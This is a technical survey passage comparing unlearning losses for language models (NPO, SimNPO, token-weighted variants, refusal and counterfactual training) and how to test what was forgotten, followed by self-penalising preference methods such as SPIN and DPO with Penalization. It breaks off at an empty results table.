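SimNPO removes the reference from NPO and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Fan and colleagues tested the second change alone by setting $\beta=0$, where neither loss has a fading weight or depends on a reference. NPO then becomes gradient ascent, and SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each response weighted by $1/|y|$. With the same kind of retain loss added to both, the length-weighted version had much better forget quality, so dividing by length helps on its own.

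On TOFU, the reference can have little effect. Before unlearning, the model gives the forget-set answers a per-token probability of about 0.99, so a 20-token answer has a reference log-probability of about −0.2. Unlearning then lowers the log-probability by tens of units, so subtracting −0.2 makes almost no difference. For such an answer, SimNPO with $\beta=2.5$ is nearly the same as NPO with $\beta=2.5/20=0.125$, close to the usual 0.1, with the loss divided by the answer's length.

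This also weakens the complaint about NPO's early weights. At a per-token probability of 0.99, SimNPO's first factor is also 0.99, so it begins as length-weighted gradient ascent. SimNPO differs from NPO in how it balances long answers against short ones and the forget loss against the retain loss.

The experiment with the half-seen forget set is the best evidence for removing the reference itself, because the set's two halves differ in memorisation but not systematically in length. A direct test would keep the reference and divide NPO's log-ratio by length. Meng and colleagues ran the equivalent test for DPO, and dividing by length recovered nearly all of SimPO's lead on a Mistral base model.

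### Whether the lead held

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with 27 tuning runs for each method. The overall score was the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score was high when attacks to detect training data worked about as well as they did on a retrained model. SimNPO scored highest at 0.53, while NPO scored 0.15. A retrained model would have scored 0.58.

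SimNPO's lead depends entirely on the privacy score, which was 0.63 for SimNPO and 0.06 for NPO. Without that score, gradient ascent with a retain loss came first with 0.87, followed by NPO with 0.69 and SimNPO with 0.49. SimNPO's forgetting score of 0.32 almost matched the 0.31 of the retrained model, which never saw the data, while NPO forgot more than that model and scored 0.52. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a developer normally has no retrained model to compare with. That rule favours settings that forget too much, and a gentler NPO run might have scored better on privacy.

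Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, found a different ranking. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B on the 5% TOFU task and for hazardous knowledge on WMDP. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model completes correctly after seeing the rest. It should stay high for retained answers and fall for forgotten ones. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the two multiple-choice tests.

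| Loss | Retained answers | Forgotten answers | Forget quality | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.85 | $10^{-14}$ | 64.6% | 58.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.00 | $3\times10^{-11}$ | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 52.6% | 56.1% |
| SimNPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 35.2% | 34.2% |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.00 | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 24.7% | 29.6% |
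| SatImp | 0.69 | 0.00 | $2\times10^{-17}$ | 24.7% | 32.0% |

On TOFU, SimNPO retained more than NPO but forgot less, and its forget quality was far below the 0.99 that Fan and colleagues reported for the same task. On WMDP, it forgot more than NPO, but the model lost most of its general knowledge. Neither loss was better at both forgetting and retention in either test, so the results mostly reflect how strongly each loss changed the model at the chosen settings.

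*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO often moves the model far from its starting point and removes much of its utility, even with a retain loss. It attributes this to the lack of any term that limits the movement. NPO has no such term either, even though it uses a reference. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), SimNPO had the best balance of the three algorithms tested on Llama 3.1, but the results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Unlearning at layer 9 cut accuracy on English chemistry questions from 86% to 0%, while unlearning at layer 30 cut it only to 81%. *LACUNA* (2026) also ranks SimNPO among the methods most resistant to attempts to retrain the forgotten facts.

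SimNPO has therefore outperformed NPO when the aim is to match a retrained model's results on privacy attacks, but less reliably on other measures. It is not a proven replacement for NPO, but it is reasonable to try alongside it, particularly if the forget set mixes familiar and unfamiliar text.

### Weighting tokens instead of responses

Like NPO, SimNPO gives every token in a response the same weight. *CALIBURN* (2026) objects to this uniform weighting and to the weight's fixed denominator, which is the reference probability in NPO and 1 in SimNPO.

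Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, proposed weighted gradient ascent, which weights each token by a power of its probability. With a power of 5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59 and one with probability 0.5 gets 0.03, so the loss stops lowering a token's probability soon after the model becomes unsure of it. They also tested token-level NPO, which applies NPO's weight to each token separately. On the 5% TOFU task with Llama 2 7B, extraction strength on retained answers was 0.17 with NPO, 0.47 with weighted gradient ascent and 0.50 with token-level NPO. Both new losses also removed more of the answers the model was meant to forget than NPO did.

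NPO gets 0.17 here and 0.58 in Yang and colleagues' runs on the same task. This gap between two tunings of NPO is larger than any other method's lead over NPO, so small differences in these tables are hard to trust.

Yang and colleagues' method, SatImp, uses the weight $p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$ for a token with probability $p$. The second factor gives little weight to tokens the model is almost certain of. The words they labelled by hand as important in TOFU answers tended to be less predictable than connecting words. With their settings of $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight peaks at a probability of 0.83 and is about seven times smaller at 0.99. They also found that weighting single tokens generally gave a better balance than weighting whole responses.

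These token-level losses remove the old answer more thoroughly, but their forget quality was worse than NPO's on the 5% Llama task in both studies. Wang and colleagues say they aim for full removal rather than resemblance to a retrained model. For a developer with the same aim, weighted gradient ascent is the simplest to try, because it needs no reference and has one setting.

A more selective approach is to decide in advance which words to forget. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) selects them with either GPT-4 or a small masked language model. The small model predicts each hidden word from the rest of the answer, and any word it gets wrong counts as unwanted. When NPO was restricted to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74% on TOFU and the model also forgot the remaining, general words. Zhou and colleagues therefore added ordinary training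 on the general words and replaced NPO with a loss that lowers the unwanted tokens' logits relative to the reference policy's. The combination kept far more utility than NPO at a similar forget quality.

This brings the reference back. A model could also reduce the logit loss without forgetting anything by lowering all its logits by the same amount, which leaves every probability unchanged.

Liao and colleagues object that any reweighting does not specify which related knowledge the model should lose or what it should answer instead. Their NPO-trained model replied to an English question about bacterial secretion systems with a string of line breaks, but still gave the information when they asked in Spanish. To address this, they combine gradient ascent with supervised training on refusals that explain why a question falls within the forbidden topic. A stronger model writes these refusals,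 which provide the replacement responses that negative-only losses omit.

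## Running an unlearning job and testing what was forgotten

Besides choosing a forget loss, the developer has to define what the model should forget, choose data that protect its other knowledge, decide whether to supply replacement answers, stop training at the right point and test the result. Mistakes in these steps can matter more than the choice between NPO and SimNPO.

The tests have to distinguish removing information from suppressing it, because the two look alike in a short conversation. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term behavioural suppression for cases where a model no longer gives an answer but the information still influences it and may be recoverable. Information is removed only when that influence is gone, and a refusal alone does not establish that.

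### Defining the forget set

Some unlearning requests name training records, such as one person's files, and those records are the forget set. Others name a fact or an ability, so the developer has to write or collect examples of it for the forget set. These requests are harder because, as Xu, Du and colleagues note, examples chosen for convenience can leave out training records that taught the model the same thing.

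The form of the examples matters too. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, had GPT-5 extract claims from scientific papers and turn each into multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason questions. They divided the questions into two sets that covered the same claims but used different question types, trained the model to forget one set and tested it on both. The table gives the percentage of exact matches before and after unlearning. Both losses included a retain loss.

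| Model and papers | Forget loss | Question types used in training | Other question types | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, computer science | Gradient ascent | 94.2 to 58.2 | 89.2 to 88.2 | 58.8 to 56.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B, computer science | NPO | 94.2 to 81.5 | 89.2 to 89.6 | 58.8 to 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | Gradient ascent | 71.9 to 55.8 | 56.5 to 56.1 | 64.8 to 63.9 |
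| Llama 3 8B, medicine | NPO | 71.9 to 26.7 | 56.5 to 15.4 | 64.8 to 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, retracted papers | NPO | 84.6 to 33.1 | 76.2 to 12.8 | 64.8 to 51.1 |

In the first three rows, the models lost the ability to answer certain types of question but retained the claims. Forgetting carried over to the other types only in the last two rows, where general knowledge also fell by 14 to 17 points. A forget set should therefore present each fact in several forms, and the developer should keep at least one form out of training for the final test.

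### Choosing retain data

Retain data should include close neighbours of the forgotten material, because unlearning usually damages these first. Paul and colleagues used claims from a similar paper that the original paper cited, and background details from the original paper.

Retain data that covers only neighbours of the forgotten material does not protect the model's other abilities. In the medical run where Llama's MMLU score fell by 17 points, its scores on the two retain sets rose from 63% to 70% and from 83% to 94%, presumably because the retain loss trained the model on those questions. The retain data should therefore also include general text and ordinary instructions, and the developer should hold back some of each for testing.

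NPO can run without retain data, but *CALIBURN* observes that researchers usually combine it with a retain objective to prevent a broad loss of knowledge. A developer who lacks the original training data can build the retain set from public text, or from answers the model wrote to ordinary prompts before unlearning.

### The retain loss and the KL penalty

The full training loss adds a second term, weighted by $\lambda$, to the forget loss:

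$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The usual choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ is the retain loss, which is ordinary supervised training on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{RT}}$. The main alternative is a KL penalty, which compares the policy with the starting model on the same data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{RT}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \mathcal{K}_{\text{RT}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{RT}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

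Implementations usually compute the KL penalty on the next-token distributions along each retained text, so they don't need to sample new responses.

The retain loss falls as the policy gives the retained text a higher probability, while the KL penalty rises as the policy's predictions move away from the starting model's. Suppose the starting model gives the next word of a retained text a probability of 0.7, a synonym 0.2 and everything else 0.1. If training changes these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the retain loss on that word falls from 0.36 to 0.11, but the KL penalty rises from 0 to 0.12. The retain loss can therefore teach the model the wording of the retain set, whereas the KL penalty also preserves the probabilities of alternative words. The KL penalty needs the starting model's predictions, so SimNPO combined with it is no longer reference-free.

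The retain loss has worked better with NPO. When Zhang and colleagues extended TOFU to test forgetting 20% and 30% of its fictitious authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method whose forget quality exceeded 0.05.

### How much weight to give the retain loss

A heavier retain loss can preserve more knowledge without reducing forgetting. Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% TOFU task, and model utility rose throughout. Forget quality also improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2, then got worse between 2 and 5.

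They attribute the improvement to the retain loss preserving the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The model then writes fluent answers with the wrong names and places, much as a retrained model does. At higher retain weights, the NPO term probably becomes too small a part of the total loss. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, because the AdamW optimiser largely cancels any change in the overall scale of the loss.

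Larger forget sets needed more weight on the retain loss. With the default weights, forget quality on the 50% task was about 0.001. A retain weight of 5 for the 50% task and 12 for the 90% task raised forget quality above 0.05 and kept model utility above 0.55. Larger tasks may need the extra weight partly because they involve more NPO updates that can damage the model. Ten passes over the forget set with a batch size of 32 take about 125 updates for the 10% task, 625 for the 50% task and 1,125 for the 90% task.

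Retain weights don't transfer directly to other losses or code. NPO starts with a weight of 1 on every token of an answer to be forgotten. If the training library averages the retain loss over tokens, each token of a 50-token retained answer gets a weight of 0.02 at $\lambda=1$. SimNPO divides the forget loss by answer length, so the same $\lambda$ gives the retain loss more influence than it has with NPO. A first search could try retain weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and extend the range if the best value is at either end.

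### Refusals and plausible alternatives

Negative-only losses suppress an answer without specifying a replacement. A developer can instead train the model to refuse, for example by pairing each forget-set question with "I don't know".

Supervised training on refusals removes little of what the model learned. Dorna and colleagues gave it a forgetting score of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a model that had never seen the data. When they used DPO to make the model prefer the refusal over the old answer, the score rose to 0.56. Supervised training probably scores lower because it mainly changes how the model begins its answer. If a test supplies the first words of the old answer, the model can still complete it.

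Gu and colleagues found the same pattern with hazardous biology. After refusal training, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 15% of open questions, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely fell, from 71.1% to 70.7%. Zhang and colleagues also saw refusals spread beyond the forget set, with models answering "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

Alternate preference optimisation (AltPO) replaces the refusal with a plausible but false answer. It turns the forget set into preference pairs in which the false answer is preferred and the true one is rejected. The model learns to answer fluently but incorrectly, as a model without the knowledge often would. In the comparison by Dorna and colleagues, AltPO had a forgetting score of 0.63 and kept 95% of the starting model's utility. DPO with refusals kept the same utility, so the choice of replacement made little difference to these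 scores. The choice matters much more to users, because they can recognise a refusal but not a false answer.

### Counterfactual answers for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, so information it was trained to forget can appear in those steps even if the answer omits it. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) applies preference training to the reasoning and the answer together.

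The starting model first writes a counterfactual answer, which changes the facts to be forgotten, and then a line of reasoning that leads to it. This text is the preferred response throughout. In each round, the current policy answers the same question again, and its output becomes the rejected response. The loss in round $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_t=\mathbb{1}[t>T]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}+\omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}$$

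$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is supervised training on the counterfactual text. For the first $T$ rounds, the policy trains only on this text and the retain data, which makes the preferred responses more likely before SimPO starts. Li, Chen and Ding chose SimPO because a reference policy would keep the model close to a version that still has the unwanted knowledge. Sampling new rejected responses each round keeps training from lowering the probability of text that the policy has already stopped generating. When they used fixed samples instead, the model forgot much less.

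The test of the method used 260 questions about public figures that a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama 8B could already answer. The model was meant to forget half of the answers and retain the other half. A judge model scored its answers and the leakage in its reasoning.

| Method | Forget questions correct | Leakage in reasoning | Retained questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.0% | 0.79 | 79.1% |
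| NPO | 37.2% | no reasoning left | 23.0% |
| Refusal in the final answer only | 5.4% | 0.64 | 10.4% |
| Reasoning that ends in a refusal | 55.0% | 0.53 | 49.6% |
| CiPO | 31.8% | 0.44 | 81.5% |

The refusal-only row is a clear case of suppression, since the model almost never gave the answer but its reasoning still revealed much of it. CiPO had the best balance and kept the retained knowledge intact. However, it still answered nearly a third of the forget questions correctly, so the paper's description of complete removal is too strong.

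The paper's other main test, a version of TOFU with reasoning, is less convincing. The NPO and refusal baselines all score zero on grade-school mathematics and about 24% on MMLU, roughly chance. These scores almost match those of a published starting model that Li, Chen and Ding rejected because it had collapsed. They say they used their own healthy checkpoint throughout, but the similarity makes it doubtful that unlearning caused all the damage to the baselines.

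CiPO also trains the model to make false statements about real people and support them with reasoning. False statements may be acceptable for invented authors in a benchmark, but a refusal is usually safer for a real person.

### Deciding when to stop

The natural target is the behaviour of a model that never saw the forget set, not a score of zero. After Dorna and colleagues applied gradient ascent with a retain loss, the forgetting score was 0.97, far above the retrained model's 0.31, and the privacy score was only 0.003. An attacker could identify the forgotten data because the model responded to it so differently from text it had never seen. Dorna and colleagues conclude that training should stop once the model has returned to its default behaviour.

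A developer normally has no retrained model on which to measure that default. Instead, the developer can score the starting model on similar texts it never saw, such as questions about newly invented people in the same format. These scores estimate how a model without the knowledge would behave. The developer can save checkpoints often and keep the first one whose forget-set scores reach that level, provided it passes the tests of retained ability.

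In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, NPO's forget quality levelled off after several passes, so the choice of checkpoint matters less than with gradient ascent. But their learning rate fell steadily after the first pass, and a run with a constant rate might not level off in the same way.

### Comparing the result with a retrained model

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) lists three properties to measure: how much knowledge the training removed, whether that knowledge stays hidden when the prompt changes slightly, and how much ability the model retains. No single score covers all three.

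TOFU's forget quality only partly tests forgetting. It is the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one, so it does not measure the size or direction of the difference between them. In the runs by Fan and colleagues, gradient ascent, which destroyed the model, and refusal training, which left it usable, both had a forget quality of about $2\times10^{-9}$.

MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, separates wording from knowledge. Its verbatim measure gives the model the start of a forgotten text and compares the continuation with the original. Its knowledge measure asks questions about the content. Its third measure, privacy leakage, should be close to zero, and a large positive value means that the forgotten texts have become suspiciously improbable. Fan and colleagues report these results for news:

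| Model | Wording of forgotten news | Knowledge of forgotten news | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retained news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |

The NPO model reproduced far less of the wording than the retrained model but answered many more questions about the content, so NPO had suppressed the text without removing most of the knowledge. Gradient ascent had the best leakage score of the three methods, but only because the model had lost all its knowledge. The leakage score is therefore meaningless without a measure of retained knowledge.

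### General ability and fluency

MMLU can understate the damage from unlearning because it is multiple-choice. Gu and colleagues evaluated models that had unlearned hazardous biology. The table also shows how many open-ended factual questions each model answered correctly and how often it followed the required answer format.

| Model | MMLU | Open questions correct | Format followed |
|---|---|---|---|
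| Zephyr 7B, before | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B, SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| 8B model, before | 63.8 | 1,720 | 100% |
| 8B model, NPO | 50.6 | 519 | 76.4% |
| 8B model, SimNPO | 55.8 | 39 | 0.8% |

Zephyr's MMLU score of 43.7 after NPO suggests a weakened but working model, but its results on the open questions show that it was nearly useless. Both models scored higher on MMLU after SimNPO than after NPO, but the 8B model answered far fewer open questions after SimNPO, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have picked the worse version of it.

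Fluency needs a separate check on both forgotten and retained topics. Dorna and colleagues include the fluency of forget-set answers in their utility score, since a model that writes gibberish when someone mentions a forgotten topic is not fit for release. Reading a few dozen answers on each kind of topic will reveal most such failures.

### Honesty about what was forgotten

Gu and colleagues argue that a model should admit it lacks the forgotten knowledge and keep to that answer. They count a response as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the knowledge, invents a substitute, or admits ignorance but changes its answer when asked again. AltPO and CiPO fail this standard because they train the model to give substitute answers.

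Each model was asked questions about hazardous biology, and its refusals were counted. It was then asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The Zephyr results below start from RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's activations on forget-set texts towards a random direction.

| Method | Refused at first | Still refused after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
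| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

RMU removed the knowledge well, but the model then made up answers. Refusal training added refusals that often disappeared after one more question. ReVa, the paper's own method, pushes the activations towards a direction extracted from the model's refusals of unanswerable questions. Its refusals were more stable, but still fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. ReVa also has to be applied after real unlearning. Without RMU first, accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed at 64.7%, the same as before, and the model refused only 2.4% of open questions.

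Requiring a model to refuse openly conflicts with forget quality, which measures how closely it resembles a model retrained without the data. A retrained model often guesses, so a model that always refuses is easy to distinguish from it. The developer has to decide which behaviour the job requires before choosing a test. Resembling a retrained model is better for a privacy request, because consistent refusals can reveal that someone asked for the removal. Open refusal is better for dangerous or medical topics, where an invented answer could hurt someone.

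### Recovery after brief retraining

If unlearning has removed the knowledge, the model should relearn it no faster than a model that never had it. Fan and colleagues retrained unlearned TOFU models for three passes over a fifth of the forget set. Forget quality fell for both NPO and SimNPO, but it stayed higher and fell more slowly after SimNPO. NPO lost its effect fastest when the retraining used the shortest answers.

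Dorna and colleagues used recovery to test the metrics. They first checked whether each metric could separate 30 models that knew the TOFU facts from 30 that did not, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. They then took several hundred unlearned models, kept those that passed the metric without losing much utility, and either stored their weights at lower precision (quantisation) or retrained them on the forget set. A retraining score of 0.5 means that retraining changed the metric twice as much in the unlearned model as in a model that had never seen the data before retraining.

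| Metric | Separates models | Stable under quantisation | Stable under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength is the most reliable metric overall. The truth ratio, on which forget quality depends, separates models best but is the worst at showing that the knowledge can return. Membership inference, in which an attacker tries to detect training data, is also fragile. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran similar tests of the metrics on models that process images as well as text. Min-K%++, a variant of membership inference, was the least reliable metric in both studies.

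Rewording the questions is a milder test that requires no retraining. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. If a model answers correctly once the questions are reworded, it has only suppressed the answers.

### Ranking the methods

SimNPO came first in the broadest ranking, the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues. UNDIAL, another method in that comparison, trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the memorised tokens.

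| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Supervised refusals | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

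SimNPO's lead depends on the privacy column, which consists entirely of membership-inference metrics, and the same study found those metrics fragile. Without that column, AltPO would score 0.76, well above SimNPO and RMU. Dorna and colleagues themselves warn that combining the scores another way gives a very different ranking. *RA²* (2026) also cautions that apparent progress in unlearning can depend heavily on the benchmark and the metric.

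The best method also depends on the task. RMU preserved only 61% of the utility here, but in the hazardous-biology test by Gu and colleagues it left Zephyr with an MMLU score of 57.5, down from 58.5, which was far better than NPO or SimNPO. RMU is the better first choice for removing dangerous knowledge spread over a whole field. For specific records that the model should treat as unseen, SimNPO with a retain loss is a reasonable start, or AltPO if the forget questions need fluent answers.

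### Removing the information from the rest of the system

A deployed model may also draw on a search index, cached answers or a long-term memory, and any of these can bring the deleted information back. Xu, Du and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that testing the model alone does not show that the information has been removed from the whole system. They also recommend setting limits for remaining influence, lost ability and unintended change before looking at the results.

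The developer has to delete the information from every connected store and test the complete system as well as the model. Later fine-tuning or quantisation can restore what unlearning suppressed, so the developer needs to rerun the held-out and reworded questions on each new version.

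## Penalising the model's own outputs during preference training

NPO and SimNPO were developed for unlearning, but researchers now also use such penalties in preference training to make a model less likely to repeat some of its own answers. These answers are natural targets because the model already gives them high probability, so penalising them is less likely to cause the squeezing effect than penalising unlikely text. However, many of a model's own answers are good, and the penalty risks making those less likely too.

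### Choosing which outputs to penalise

Penalising every sample equally would teach the model nothing. Suppose it answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each training step lowers the log-probability of the answer it just sampled. With a step size of 1, the logit of A falls by 0.4 in 60% of steps and rises by 0.6 in the other 40%, so the average change is zero, as it is for B and C. The training signal must come from selecting some samples over others, or from comparing them with different text.

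One way to choose the rejected response is to sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model and take the worst. Meng and colleagues built the pairs for their instruction-tuned models this way. This method estimates quality directly, but it still rejects the worst response when all of them are good, as when Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one refusal over another.

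A developer without a reward model can treat responses from an earlier checkpoint as worse than text from a source assumed to be better. This works only while that assumption holds.

The option that takes the least compute is to penalise the greedy response, which the model produces by choosing the most likely token at every step. The developer needs only one per prompt and can store it before training. But a greedy response may be excellent, and because it is always the same likely answer, the updates from penalising it do not cancel out as they do for random samples.

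### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used responses from earlier checkpoints. Their method, SPIN, needs only the example answers from supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt. The example answer $y$ becomes the preferred response and $y'$ the rejected one. With the usual logistic function, the loss is DPO's, with $\pi_t$ as the reference:

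$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}},\;y'\sim\pi_t}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The trained policy then writes the rejected responses for the next round.

At the start of a round, the gradients from the negatives (the model's own samples) cancel on average, so the first update is in effect fine-tuning on the example answers. The negatives begin to matter once the policy has moved. Fine-tuning also raises the probability of the model's own mistakes when they resemble the examples in style, and the loss gives more weight to pairs in which this has happened.

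SPIN has a natural stopping point, where the policy's distribution equals that of the example answers, $p_{\text{data}}$. The example answer $y$ and the model's own answer $y'$ then come from the same distribution, so the average gap between their scores is zero for any new policy. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average loss cannot fall below its value at a gap of zero, 0.69, which the unchanged policy already achieves.

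Training does not necessarily settle at this point. Chen and colleagues show that the exact solution of each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the examples contain two answers equally often and the policy gives the first a probability of 0.6. With $\beta=2$, the next policy lowers this to 0.55, and with $\beta=1$ to exactly 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability falls to about 0.025, and the following round overshoots even further in the other direction. Exact updates converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution, which limits the overshoot, but even with the theorem, practitioners still have to decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger coefficient as the policy approaches the target.

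The SPIN paper tested the method on a Mistral 7B model that had already been fine-tuned on UltraChat, using 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3 and the last two together about 1.0. More supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one point, so the comparison with the model's own responses produced gains that further imitation did not.

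SPIN matched Zephyr, a DPO model trained on about 62,000 preference pairs, after one round and beat it after two. But Zephyr's $\beta$ of 0.1 was probably too high, and SPIN's preferred responses came from stronger OpenAI models rather than people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples limits how well SPIN can perform.

The contrast also weakens as the policy's responses become more like the examples. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds a response from the original model and ranks it below the policy's latest response, so each prompt still has a clearly older response for comparison. This variant needs no reference policy.

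### Using the model's own answers as an anchor

The model's own responses can also take the opposite role. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to make a model less harmful using only the responses that people had labelled as harmful. They argued that the preferred responses in safety datasets are often harmful too. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation, replaces the preferred response with the average over $K$ of the model's own:

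$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{i\le K}\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)-\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward, $y_l$ is the harmful response and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the model's own responses. The coefficient $\alpha$ replaces $\beta$ for the harmful response. The general form allows a different reference policy for each part, but the experiments used the starting model for both. Without the $y_i$, the loss has the same form as NPO's.

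Averaging limits the influence of any single bad sample. Suppose two of the model's own responses have implicit rewards of 2 and −2, and the harmful response has 0. DPO on the two separate pairs would give them weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so it would put more weight on raising the probability of the response that training has made less likely, even if that response is bad. The averaged loss gives both responses the same weight.

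Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on about 14,000 prompts with $K=11$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.1$. Reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on harmful responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
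| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO with the model's own responses preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| Full method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| Full method without the model's own responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Full method, responses sampled without instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

The anchor helps, since removing it made every score worse. Duan and colleagues generated the anchor responses by prompting the model with instructions, some of them moral. When they used ordinary samples without those instructions, training barely reduced harmfulness (last row). Much of the method's benefit therefore comes from teaching the model to behave by default as it does when instructed to behave well.

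Compared with DPO on the same data, averaging reduced harmfulness further but lowered helpfulness by more than a point. The method also needs many samples, most of which Duan and colleagues generated before training to save time.

### DPO with Penalization

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, keeps the ordinary preference pair and adds a negative-only penalty on a third response, the reference policy's greedy one. The argument is that preference data often come from other models, so they contain nothing that corrects the habits of the model under training. For each pair, DPO with Penalization works as follows:

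1. Before training, generate the reference policy's greedy response $y_g$ to the prompt and store it.
2. Compute the DPO loss on the preferred and rejected responses.
3. Compute the policy's own margin on the pair, $\Delta_\theta$, and treat it as a constant when computing gradients.
4. If the margin is negative, add a penalty on $y_g$ in proportion to its size. Otherwise add nothing.

In the best version, the total loss is

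$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\max(0,-\Delta_\theta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ can be SimNPO, NPO or token-level unlikelihood. The penalty acts only while the policy finds the rejected response more likely than the preferred one.

Sun trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with this loss and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2.

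| Model | Loss | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
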